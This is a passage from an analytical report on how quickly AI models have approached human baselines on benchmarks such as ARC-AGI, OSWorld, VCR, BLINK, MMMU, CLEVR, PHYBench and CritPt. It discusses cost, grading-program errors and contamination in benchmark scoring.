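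The true crossing may have come a few weeks earlier, since 55.5% is within the uncertainty of the human average. Programs were also tested on the hidden puzzles, which are generally harder than the public ones the crowd workers saw. However, o3 had not yet reached the level of the two original testers. With much more computation, it scored 88%, about 90% of their score.

Cost qualifies this crossing more than any other in the record. The 76% score cost an estimated $200 per puzzle, and the 88% score an estimated $20,000. LeGris and colleagues paid their crowd workers $10 for five puzzles, or $2 per puzzle, so in December 2024 an AI system could match an ordinary person on these puzzles only at about a hundred times the price. The o3 model that OpenAI later released to the public scored 53% at its medium setting, below the crowd workers' average.

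### ARC-AGI-2: from 3% to 85% in nine months

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competitions, released a harder version of ARC-AGI in March 2025. The new puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver has to cut out a framed part of the grid, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole with the same shape. The best prize-eligible entry of 2024 scored 56.0% on the first version and 2.5% on the new one, while o3 scored 53.0% and 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as noise.

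The foundation tested 407 members of the public and kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. Its leaderboard therefore lists a human panel at 100%, although no individual is known to have scored that high. It lists the average person at 60%, as Johnivan (2025) reported in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'*.

Other averages are possible. Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 66% of attempts at individual test grids, and in 75% when results are grouped by puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the higher figures include many easy training puzzles. On the puzzles used to rank models, an average of about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, a success rate of 53% or lower. The testers may also have underperformed, because they had 90 minutes and earned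 $5 per solved puzzle, which made it sensible to skip the hard ones.

The best score was 3.0% in May 2025. By 3 November, when the year's competition closed, it had reached 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). That is 40% of the 60% human average, the lower edge of the half-way band. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% in December, so models passed half of that average in November or December. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%, above all of these averages but below the panel's 100%.

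The crossing took three months, counted from the competition result. Some other system may have entered the band earlier in the autumn, but the crossing took at most nine months, because no model scored above 3.0% in May. If the human average is really about 53%, models reached human level in December, only about a month after the competition result.

Cost matters less here than on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per puzzle, compared with $17 for the human testers, and the competition winner, which scored 24%, cost $0.20.

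Gemini's score of 84.6% also indicates that most of the puzzles people failed were probably just hard for them. The LessWrong post discusses another possible explanation, that many puzzles have several equally good solutions. In that case, even a perfect solver would often miss the official one, so a score as high as Gemini's would be unlikely.

### OSWorld: using a computer

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives models 369 tasks on a working computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or removing one website's cookies from a browser. The model sees the screen, a text list of what is on it, or both, and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. A script then checks the result, for example by looking for the cookies in the browser's files. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and the model should recognise this and stop.

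The human baseline on OSWorld is 72.36%, set by computer science students who had not used the software before. People who knew the programs would probably have scored higher. In April 2024 the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.24%, which is 17% of the human score. A model enters the half-way band at 28.9%.

OSWorld's release in April 2024 therefore can't be used as a starting date, and the original results don't give a crossing time. The lack of a crossing time doesn't justify counting the benchmark as a censored case, because it doesn't show that models have stayed below the students.

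In the early results, GPT-4 scored 12.24% from the text list alone, while the best model that worked from screenshots scored 5.80%. Xie and colleagues found that models had trouble turning what they saw into exact positions to click. People were much more consistent across types of task. They scored 70% to 75% on every type, while GPT-4 ranged from 3% on tasks that combined several programs to 27% on professional software.

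### Learning from answers that a program can check

Larger models alone do not explain these crossings. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from how MATH scores rose with model size and calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had 175 billion, or about 10¹¹. They concluded that progress would require new algorithms. Developers scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 still reached only about 34%.

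One of the new methods was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. OpenAI has not published the details of how it trained o1, but in its simplest form the method works like this:

1. The model tries a problem many times and writes out its reasoning each time.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers.

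For the marble problem, the program only has to check whether the answer is 7. Nobody has to grade the reasoning, so the developer can repeat the process over a huge number of problems.

According to OpenAI, o1 learned in this way to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one fails. Older models could not make use of written reasoning like this. When Hendrycks and colleagues asked models to write out a solution before answering, accuracy on MATH fell because the models' own solutions misled them.

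The gains were largest where answers are easy to check. From GPT-4o to o1, the score rose by 35 points on MATH and by 33 on GPQA's physics questions, but by only 8 on its biology questions. When OpenAI had people compare GPT-4o's and o1-preview's answers to open-ended requests, they strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, data analysis and programming, but not for some writing tasks, where no program can decide which answer is right.

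### Spending more computation on each answer

Developers can also let a model compute for longer when it answers, with a longer chain of thought or with many attempts at the same question, as Gemini Ultra did on MMLU. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems with one attempt and o1 solved 74%. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, o1 solved 83%, and it solved 93% when a second, trained program picked the best of 1,000 attempts.

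ARC-AGI suits this approach particularly well because a model can test possible rules on each puzzle's example grids. It can write a short program for a rule, run it on the examples and discard it if the results don't match. One system that LeGris and colleagues describe had GPT-4o write about 8,000 of these programs, then took a vote among the answers from those that passed. It scored 42% on the public puzzles, about twice what Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored with a simple prompt. Other systems briefly retrain the model on each puzzle's examples. Every top team in the 2024 competition used some method of adapting to each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of this research, credits computation at answer time, rather than more pre-training, for the rise to near-human scores on ARC-AGI-1.

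Returns on extra computation diminish quickly. Spending a hundred times as much per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle cut o3's error only from 24% to 12%. Voting also helps less once a model reasons well. On GPQA Diamond, a vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by 5.5 points and o1's by 0.7. A crossing that depends on heavy computation can therefore be far from a crossing at an ordinary price, as on ARC-AGI-1, although a later model may close that gap.

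### The tasks that fell first

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the kind of test that models have now largely mastered. The questions are in text, the answers are easy to grade, and an expert needs at most a few hours. GPQA and MATH fit this description completely, and ARC-AGI fits it when its grids are written as numbers.

Epoch AI judges that visual reasoning is improving quickly but lags behind. Its staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models which step of the manual first uses each part. The best models got about 40% right. People could do the task in well under half an hour, though Epoch AI did not measure a proper human baseline.

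A program can check PhysBench answers, which is one of the features that helped on the other tests. Developers could therefore train a model on similar questions. But the check is only available during training. Unlike an ARC-AGI puzzle, a PhysBench question has no worked examples that a model could use to test its answer.

Early evidence suggests that reasoning alone does not help much on PhysBench. The score rose by about 6 points from GPT-4o to o1, compared with 27 on GPQA Diamond. A model that misjudges where a cart is in the picture will predict the wrong collision even if its later reasoning is sound.

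## VCR, BLINK, MMMU and CLEVR: tests that require seeing

Four earlier tests ask questions about pictures, as PhysBench does. On VCR and BLINK, the best model began at about half of the human score, and there is no record of a model reaching human level on either test. On MMMU, the best model began at about two thirds of the human score. On CLEVR, which uses computer-drawn pictures, a neural network reportedly passed the human score within months.

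| | VCR | BLINK | MMMU | PhysBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2018 | April 2024 | November 2023 | January 2025 |
| First best score | 44.0% | 51.26% | 56.8% | 49.49% |
| Human baseline | 85.0% | 95.70% | 82.6% (middle of three) | 95.87% |
| Score from guessing | 6.25% | 38.09% | 22.1% | 25% |
| Start ratio | 51.8% | 53.6% | 68.8% | 51.6% |
| Chance-corrected ratio | 47.9% | 22.9% | 57.4% | 34.6% |
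| Times the error must halve | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

### VCR: an answer and a reason

*From Recognition to Cognition* (2018) introduced Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), a set of 290,000 questions about 110,000 film stills. For each question, the model picks one of four answers, then one of four justifications for the right answer. In one still, a person points a gun at someone in a bank. The right answer is that two of the people are robbing the bank and the person at gunpoint is its manager. The right justification mentions that the second robber is waiting for someone to open what looks like a bank vault in the background.

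VCR's main score counts a question only if both the answer and the justification are right, so random guessing would score 6.25%. R2C, a network that the VCR team built for the task, scored 44.0%. For the human baseline, five crowd workers answered 200 questions and five others chose the justifications. Their majority votes scored 85.0% on the same measure.

VCR starts in the half-way band only because of this joint scoring. R2C picked the right answer 65.1% of the time, compared with 91.0% for people, a ratio of 71.5%. The ratio for justifications is 72.4%, and multiplying the two ratios gives 52%. Each PhysBench question requires a single choice among four options, so 71.5% is the better comparison. By that measure, R2C was much closer to human performance on VCR than GPT-4o was on PhysBench.

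By 2020, a combination of 15 models had raised the best joint score to 70.5%, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The highest score on HyperAI's *Visual Question Answering On Vcr Q Ar Test*, which gives no dates, is 81.6%, by GPT4RoI. That is 96% of the human score, which is above the near-human threshold but below human level.

*Multimodal Deep Learning* (January 2023) still described VCR as far from solved, so the crossing time is at least about 50 months. As with DROP, a longer minimum would be misleading because developers may have stopped reporting the test.

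The human score is also imprecise. It is based on 200 questions, which gives it a margin of error of about five points either way. GPT4RoI is 3.4 points below it, within that margin, so models may have reached human level on VCR without the scores showing it.

### BLINK: questions that take a few seconds

*BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) consists of 3,807 multiple-choice questions based on 14 classic computer-vision tasks. One task is to say which of two marked points in a photograph is closer to the camera. Another is to say whether the camera moved left or right between two views of an object. The questions need no specialist knowledge, and people can answer most of them within seconds.

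People averaged 95.70% on BLINK, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, scored 51.26%. Both scores are within two points of those for PhysBench. But many BLINK questions have only two or three options, so guessing yields 38.09%, just under the lower edge of the half-way band. GPT-4V's score was less than a quarter of the way from guessing to the human score. According to the project page for *BLINK* (2024), some models did worse than guessing on five of the tasks, including the camera movement task.

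*PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), a report by the DeepCybo team on its own model for robots, includes a re-evaluation of BLINK from September 2026.

| Model | Thinking setting | Score | Share of human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | Minimal | 89.2% | 93.2% |
| PhysBrain 1.5, 8 billion parameters | | 87.9% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Low | 85.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters (Alibaba) | | 81.7% | 85.4% |
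| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Low | 80.6% | 84.2% |

Fu and colleagues released BLINK on 18 April 2024. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 1.7 points below the near-human threshold of 90.9%, so on this evidence BLINK's crossing time is more than 29 months.

The three large commercial models might score higher with more time to think, but the DeepCybo team reports only one setting for each. The effect is hard to predict, since the model with the least thinking did best. GPT-6 Astra averaged 73.3 across all 28 tests in the re-evaluation, slightly above Gemini's 73.0, so its low score does not mean that it is weak at visual tasks in general.

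The comparison with 2024 is also inexact. GPT-4V's score is for the test half of BLINK, but the re-evaluation may have used the validation half, as the project's public leaderboard does.

Between the two evaluations, the lowest error rate fell from 48.7% to 10.8%. It halved 2.2 times, or once every 13 months. It would have to halve another 1.3 times to reach the human level, which would take about a year and a half at that pace.

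### MMMU: three scores for human experts

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) is a visual counterpart to MMLU. It contains 11,550 college-level questions in 30 subjects, with images such as diagrams, sheet music and medical scans. One question uses a diagram of a simple computing machine, in which a double circle marks a state where the machine accepts its input. GPT-4V detected the double circles but failed to interpret them correctly.

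MMMU's human baseline comes from 90 final-year college students, three for each subject. Each student answered the 30 validation questions in one subject, out of 900 in total, and could use their textbooks but not the internet. Yue and colleagues report a worst, a middle and a best expert score, each of which combines the results of specialists in different subjects.

| Expert baseline | GPT-4V, November 2023 (56.8%) | GPT-4o, May 2024 (69.1%) |
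|---|---|---|
| Worst: 76.2% | 74.5% of baseline | 90.7% of baseline |
| Middle: 82.6% | 68.8% | 83.7% |
| Best: 88.6% | 64.1% | 78.0% |

MMMU therefore started above the half-way band on any baseline, so it can only show how long the last third of the rise takes. The scores that Yue and colleagues list end with GPT-4o, which was still 7.1 points below the weakest experts. Models have very likely passed that baseline since, given how much better o1 did than GPT-4o on other expert exams four months later. But the listed scores end before any of the three crossings, so MMMU adds no crossing time to the record.

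GPT-4V did best where the pictures were simple. It scored 76.3% in the humanities and social sciences and 41.7% in technology and engineering, where questions often combine a detailed diagram with a calculation. PhysBench questions depend on details of position and movement, though they don't require textbook calculations.

### CLEVR: a world with 96 kinds of object

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and about a million questions about them. One question requires the network to find the big sphere, then the brown metal object to its left, then the cylinder to the left of that object, and give the cylinder's size. For the human baseline, three crowd workers answered each of 5,500 questions, and the majority answer counted.

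CLEVR probably started above the half-way band, measured by its best first score. Accounts of it usually give a human score of 92.6% and a score of about 52% for a standard network, and say that a purpose-built network passed people within months. Johnson and colleagues also tested a better network at the start, which could focus on parts of a picture. It was much better than the standard network at naming an object's colour, shape, size or material, and scored 93% when such a question involved a single spatial relation.

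The rest of the rise could be quick because a computer generated everything in the test. Each object has one of three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours, so a network only has to recognise 96 kinds of object. Each picture also contains all the information needed to answer the question, whereas a VCR question about a bank robbery requires some knowledge of banks.

The questions are just as regular. Each one corresponds to a short program. For example, "How many red things are there?" means taking all the objects, keeping the red ones and counting them. Johnson and colleagues built the questions from 90 families of these programs and ran each program on the known contents of the scene to get the answer. This gave networks about 700,000 training questions with reliable answers, made in the same way as the test questions.

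The test also showed engineers what to fix. When a question asked whether two objects had the same colour or size, every network scored about 50%, about what guessing would give. Johnson and colleagues suggested adding an explicit memory, so that a network could hold one object's attributes while examining another. A designer could add a part for comparisons without improving the rest of the network.

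Such a solution may not work outside CLEVR. Johnson and colleagues warned that a system hand-built around CLEVR's rules might do well on it but fail on real scenes. In one experiment, they trained networks on pictures where cubes came in four colours and cylinders in the other four, then tested them on pictures with the colours swapped. The best network's accuracy at naming the colours of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%.

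### Visual tests have moved at about half the speed

The next table pairs each of the two visual tests that began in the half-way band with a text test from about the same time. It compares how long the error took to halve, because the error had further to fall on some tests than on others.

| Test | Questions about | Start ratio | Months to human level | Months per halving of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
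| VCR (2018) | Pictures | 51.8% | More than about 50 | 15 to 27 |
| HellaSwag (2019) | Text | 49.5% | 41 | 11 |
| BLINK (2024) | Pictures | 53.6% | More than 29 | 13 |
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | Text | 56% | 10 | 7 |

The VCR figure covers the rise to 70.5%, which happened sometime in 2020. The GPQA figure covers the 27 months to February 2026, by which time models were far ahead of the experts.

In both pairs, error took longer to halve on the visual test. It took nearly twice as long on BLINK as on GPQA Diamond. The ratio is similar for ImageNet (20 to 24 months) and SQuAD (10 to 11 months), though ImageNet scores rose several years earlier.

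Progress was also slow on Visual Question Answering (VQA), a yearly contest with questions about photographs. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* gives the winning score in 2020 as 76.4%, up almost 40% since 2015, compared with 80.8% for people. If that rise is relative, the first winner had about 68% of the human score. Models still hadn't reached human level in 2020, but they had by late 2023, when Yue and colleagues cited a score of 85%. On SQuAD 2.0, which started at 74%, models reached human level in nine months.

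This evidence is suggestive and comes from only a few tests. VCR's joint scoring makes its error rate larger than scoring a single choice would. The BLINK scores come from models run at low thinking settings, while GPQA scores usually come from models run at full effort. Visual tests have probably taken somewhat longer than text tests from the same starting score, perhaps up to twice as long.

### Points that models earn without looking

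Part of the difference may come from the starting scores. If a model can work out some answers from the wording alone, its first score overstates how well it sees.

This effect was large on VCR. BERT, which received the questions and options but no pictures, scored 35.0%, or 41% of the human score. A model without any pictures was therefore already in the half-way band. BERT's lead over guessing was 76% as large as R2C's. Removing the visual information from R2C lowered its validation score from 43.1% to 33.8%, while replacing its BERT word representations with older ones lowered it to 18.3%.

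The VCR team tried to prevent shortcuts by reusing each correct answer as a wrong option for three other questions, so that no answer would look right by its style. Given only the options, BERT scored 7.3%, barely better than guessing. But when BERT was also given the question, it could often pick the answer that fitted.

Without images, GPT-4 scored 34.9% on MMMU, and its lead over guessing was 37% as large as GPT-4V's. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4V write a detailed description of each picture, then gave only the description to a text model. The text model did well on MMMU but failed on BLINK.

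Yue and colleagues found that captions hardly helped on MMMU, raising the text model Vicuna-13B's score only from 31.0% to 32.7%. Their captions came from LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model than GPT-4V, which probably explains the disagreement.

Once a model has gained the easy points, it has to improve at seeing, and better language skills help less. This explanation fits VCR well, but it does not account for the slow progress on BLINK, because Fu and colleagues chose tasks that a model cannot solve from descriptions of the images.

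### Misread pictures

Another explanation is that a mistake in reading the picture carries through to every later step. R2C correctly predicted that one person in a VCR scene would say how cute another's children are, but its justification mentioned a crib that wasn't in the scene. The correct justification was that the second person was showing the first a photo.

Experts who examined 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes on MMMU attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. Some of the perception errors were elementary, such as misjudging a left-to-right, top-to-bottom order. Even with perfect perception, GPT-4V would still have made more than half of the mistakes.

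Later models made similar errors on much simpler material. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with human norms on 51 tasks, some from clinical test batteries. One task is to match an object with a picture of it from an awkward angle.

*The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on six simple tasks, such as counting circles, first with flat drawings and then with 3D versions. Its average fell from 73.5% to 55.3%, and its score on a task with numbered shapes fell from 98% to 19%. A Qwen model's average rose slightly in 3D, from 39.8% to 44.5%, but both averages were low for such easy tasks.

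Longer reasoning only partly makes up for this. *BLINK-Twice* (2025), a harder test inspired by BLINK, finds that a chain of thought helps somewhat, but models that reason mainly in words still depend on their first impression of the image. It suggests future models should look at the image again as they reason. Dependence on a first impression would help explain why o1 improved so much more on GPQA Diamond than on PhysBench.

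### Too few examples of the right kind

Models may misread pictures because little of their training data teaches visual skills such as judging depth. People rarely write down which of two spots in a photograph is closer to the camera, so a model trained on captions gets few examples. Fu and colleagues note that language is too imprecise for many such tasks.

The pictures in BLINK contain enough information to answer its questions. In 2024, specialised vision programs, each built for a single task, beat GPT-4V by 38.7 points on judging depth and 34.6 on camera movement. Fu and colleagues took this as a sign that general models could catch up with the right data and training.

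The 2026 re-evaluation supports them. In 2024, open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters scored between 35% and 42% on BLINK, about the same as guessing. PhysBrain 1.5, with 8 billion parameters, scored 87.9%, so size alone does not explain the low scores in 2024.

The DeepCybo team built PhysBrain 1.5 by training Qwen3-VL further, which raised its BLINK score by 6.2 points. The added training data included the public datasets that Fu and colleagues drew on for BLINK's questions about depth, counting, spatial relations and object location. It may therefore include some of BLINK's own pictures, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tests.

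Two other results show how much the gain depends on training data that closely matches the test. On MindCube, which tests spatial reasoning across several views, the same training raised the score from 33.9% to 86.2%, above GPT-6 Astra's 78.8%. The training data included MindCube's own training set. The DeepCybo team lists no such set for MMSI-Bench, another test in the same group, and the score there rose only from 30.8% to 41.0%, below Astra's 57.9%. A developer who trained a model on questions like those in PhysBench could therefore raise its PhysBench score much faster than the history of VCR and BLINK suggests, without improving its understanding of physical scenes as much.

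## Written physics problems: PHYBench, CritPt and the 2026 expert re-grading

PHYBench poses physics problems entirely in words. When it was released in April 2025, the best model's score was 60% of the human baseline, at the top of the half-way band. Under the original grading, three leading models of 2026 still scored below the physics students who set that baseline. When a group of physicists had the same models' answers re-graded, all three scored well above the students. Most of the apparent gap came from a grading program that rejected correct formulas.

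### How PHYBench compares formulas

Students at Peking University wrote and revised PHYBench's 500 problems, which range from school exercises to olympiad level. Each problem asks for a single formula, such as T = 2mg + 4mv₀²/l for the tension in a string, where m is a ball's mass, v₀ its speed and l the string's length.

A program grades the answers in three steps:

1. It converts the model's formula and the reference formula to a standard form.
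2. It turns each formula into a tree, in which every number, variable and operation is a node.
3. It counts the nodes it must insert, delete or replace to turn the reference tree into the model's tree, and divides by the number of nodes in the reference tree. The result is the relative edit distance, r.

The partial-credit score follows from r:

- r = 0: 100 points
- r between 0 and 0.6: 60 − 100r points
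- r of 0.6 or more: 0 points

If the reference tree has 20 nodes and the model's formula differs from it by two changes, r is 0.1 and the answer earns 50 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 36.9% and the students' 61.9% are accuracy scores, which count only answers that earn 100 points.

The students were a strong comparison group, since 50 of the 81 had performed at gold-medal level in the Chinese Physics Olympiad. But the baseline comes from 559 valid answers, little more than one per problem. The students also reported unclear problems, which helped the organisers cut the set from 757 problems to 500. This probably raised the human score a little, because problems that confused people were more likely to be removed.

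### A correct answer that earned nothing

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a PHYBench problem about four identical balls, each of weight P. Three touch each other on a smooth table, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres, and the fourth sits on top. The task is to find the tension T in the rope.

1. The four centres form a regular tetrahedron. The line from the top centre to each lower centre makes an angle with the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3) and whose sine is 1/√3.
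2. The three lower balls carry the top one. If each pushes on it with force N, then 3N√(2/3) = P, so N = P/√6.
3. The top ball pushes each lower ball outward with N/√3 = P/(3√2).
4. The rope leaves each lower ball in two directions 60° apart, so it pulls the ball inward with 2T cos 30° = √3 T. Setting this equal to P/(3√2) gives T = P/(3√6).

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave exactly this answer. Multiplying the top and bottom of its fraction by √6 gives the reference answer, √6P/18. Both equal 13.6% of a ball's weight. The program gave the model no points, not even partial credit. PHYBench is meant to accept all equivalent forms, so the conversion to a standard form must have failed.

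### How the auditors assigned blame

Ansari and colleagues, a team led from Yale University, audited six physics benchmarks. They used only questions in text with a definite final answer.

- **PHYBench:** the 100 problems with public solutions.
- **PRISM-Physics:** a random sample of 100 advanced problems.
- **UGPhysics:** a random sample of 100 undergraduate problems.
- **HLE-Physics:** 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist academic knowledge.
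- **CMT-Benchmark:** 50 questions on the theory of condensed matter, such as magnets and superconductors.
- **CritPt:** 56 of 70 research-level challenges.

The auditors sorted each failure into one of three categories. In a model error, the question and the official answer are sound and the model is wrong. In a grader error, the model is right but the grader marks its answer wrong. In a benchmark error, the question or the official answer is faulty.

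| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 |

The model made only 19 of the 308 errors. Grader errors were most common on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where rule-based programs mark the answers. In a PRISM-Physics problem about a diver entering the water, GPT-5.6 Sol's results for all four parts matched the official ones but received no credit.

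Some benchmark errors are easy to spot. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector, but gives neither its speed nor the distance. An HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, which can't be negative, but the official answer is −√2. The question's author made a mistake in the last line of arithmetic, and the correct answer is 2 − √2.

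In the genuine errors, models often failed to answer the exact question. In all four attempts at a PHYBench problem about sodium light passing through two slits, GPT-5.6 Sol used the wavelength it was told to exclude. In an HLE-Physics problem, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers.

### Scores before and after

Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty questions from four benchmarks. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they repaired faulty questions where they could, for example by adding a missing convention. They then re-tested the models and used a language model to judge whether each answer was equivalent to the official one. The scores are percentages averaged over four attempts, except for the original CritPt scores, which are averaged over five.

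| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, missing questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 | 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 | 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 | 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 | 45.2 |
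| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 | 85.5 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 | 67.5 |

On PHYBench, the three models' original scores differed by up to 20 points, but their corrected scores are within 3 points of each other. The original ranking mostly reflected whether the grading program could read the way each model wrote formulas.

The last column shows how much of the increase remains if GPT-5.6 Sol fails every question that the auditors removed. The model still gains more than 50 points on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. On HLE-Physics the increase disappears, because the model averaged about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and 91 out of 116 after it.

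The auditors reasonably removed questions with wrong official answers, but on HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics they checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. Any faulty questions it passed stayed in, which favours the model. The bias is probably modest. If 20 of the HLE-Physics questions it passed also had wrong official answers, removing them would lower its corrected score from 78.7% to about 74%.

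The auditors' judgments are also uncertain. Physics PhD students reviewed the failures on these four benchmarks and could see an AI-written preliminary review as they did so. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. In 19 of those 56, they disagreed about whether the question or the model was at fault, and 13 of the 19 were HLE-Physics cases. PHYBench had only six disputes in which one reviewer blamed the model, too few to change its result much.

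### CritPt's apparent ceiling

More than 50 physicists wrote CritPt, which Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*. According to Epoch AI, its unpublished problems resemble a new researcher's first projects. In an early independent test, reported by The Decoder, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.1%. Scores later levelled off at about a third. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a system that lets a model work through a problem in many steps, reached 31.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now has the best score on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, at 35.7%.

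The audit suggests that this ceiling is mostly an artefact. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited challenges before any repairs, so the repairs explain only about five points of the increase. The rest comes from differences in how the two teams tested and graded the model.

One of these differences is tool use, which is unrelated to grading errors. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could use software tools in the audit, but Artificial Analysis ran the original test without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the audit and still tripled its score, so tools can't explain the whole increase.

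The answer key is another weak point, because CritPt's official solutions are secret and the auditors had to derive their own. Only one reviewer worked on each challenge, and reviewers could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. If a reviewer missed a mistake that models also tend to make, a model that made the same mistake would get credit for it.

Results from two other groups support the main finding. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version, as Ansari and colleagues report. CritPt's creators have also released a revised edition. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, seven models each solved the same 30 of the revised edition's 70 problems in all five attempts, so those problems were too easy to separate the leading models. Each of the seven therefore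 scored at least 43% on the revised edition, more than the best score on the original.

CritPt still adds no crossing time, because its leaderboard gives no human score.

### Has a model passed the PHYBench students?

By the original grading, none of the three models reached the students' average on PHYBench. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 46.5%, which is 75% of that average. PHYBench would then be a censored case, with a crossing time of more than 17 months as of September 2026.

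Under the corrected grading, all three models score far above the students' 61.9% and also above the top quartile's 71.4%. But Ansari and colleagues did not re-grade the students' answers or test new students. The students' score covers the whole benchmark, including the faulty questions, and the original grading may have rejected some of their correct answers too.

The grading cannot have rejected as large a share of the students' correct answers as of the models'. If 13% of all PHYBench questions are faulty, as in the audited sample, the students can have solved at most 87%. They got credit for 61.9%, so the grading accepted at least 71% of their correct answers. GPT-5.6 Sol solved at least 78.5 of the 100 audited questions on average but got credit for only 26.5, or about a third. Either the students wrote their formulas in forms closer to the reference answers, or someone graded their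 work more carefully.

On these figures, GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of the average student unless the original grading wrongly rejected more than a fifth of the students' correct answers. So a model has probably passed the human baseline, at most 17 months after PHYBench's release. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did almost as well, was released in February 2026, ten months after PHYBench.

The starting point is as doubtful as the finish. If the program accepted about 59% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers, the same share as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the older model actually solved about 62% of the problems in April 2025. The students solved between 62% and 87%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro would have started at 71% or more of the human level, above the half-way band. This is only an indication, because nobody has re-graded its answers.

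Contamination could also have raised the corrected scores, because the audit used the only PHYBench problems whose solutions are public. PHYBench is best recorded as a probable crossing within 17 months and left out of any average. Its case also shows that a benchmark can appear censored only because of its grading. This fault is unlikely on PhysBench, where a model only has to name one of four options.

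### Olympiad exams

Real exams allow a firmer comparison with humans because thousands of contestants have sat them under the same marking rules. *HiPhO* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 models with the official medal cut-offs on 13 physics olympiad exams from 2024 and 2025, which contain 360 problems in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the gold-medal score on 12 of the exams and silver on the other.

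| Exam | Gold cut-off | Best model | Best contestant |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Physics Olympiad 2025 | 19.7 | 22.7 | 29.2 |
| Asian Physics Olympiad 2025 | 23.3 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
| European Physics Olympiad 2025 | 16.5 | 14.9 | 27.0 |
| Pan Pearl River Delta mechanics test 2024 | 51.0 | 79.0 | 51.0 |

The same model had scored 60% of the human level on PHYBench five months earlier, against students who were mostly olympiad gold medallists. One would expect this contrast if PHYBench's grading program had rejected many of the model's correct answers. Olympiad marking also gives generous partial credit, which may explain part of the difference.

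HiPhO is less prone to the rope-tension fault. If a rule-based check rejects an answer, a language model checks it again. For the seven papers with an official marking scheme, the language model also awards points for correct steps, and the higher of the two scores counts. Experts checked every question and answer against the original exam. Any remaining grading errors probably favour the models being tested, because each answer gets more than one chance to earn points.

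The best contestants still outscored the models on most papers. Yu and colleagues name optics and problems that give data in a figure as the models' main weaknesses, and every model scored below 66% in optics.

### PhysElite: a gap that may be partly false

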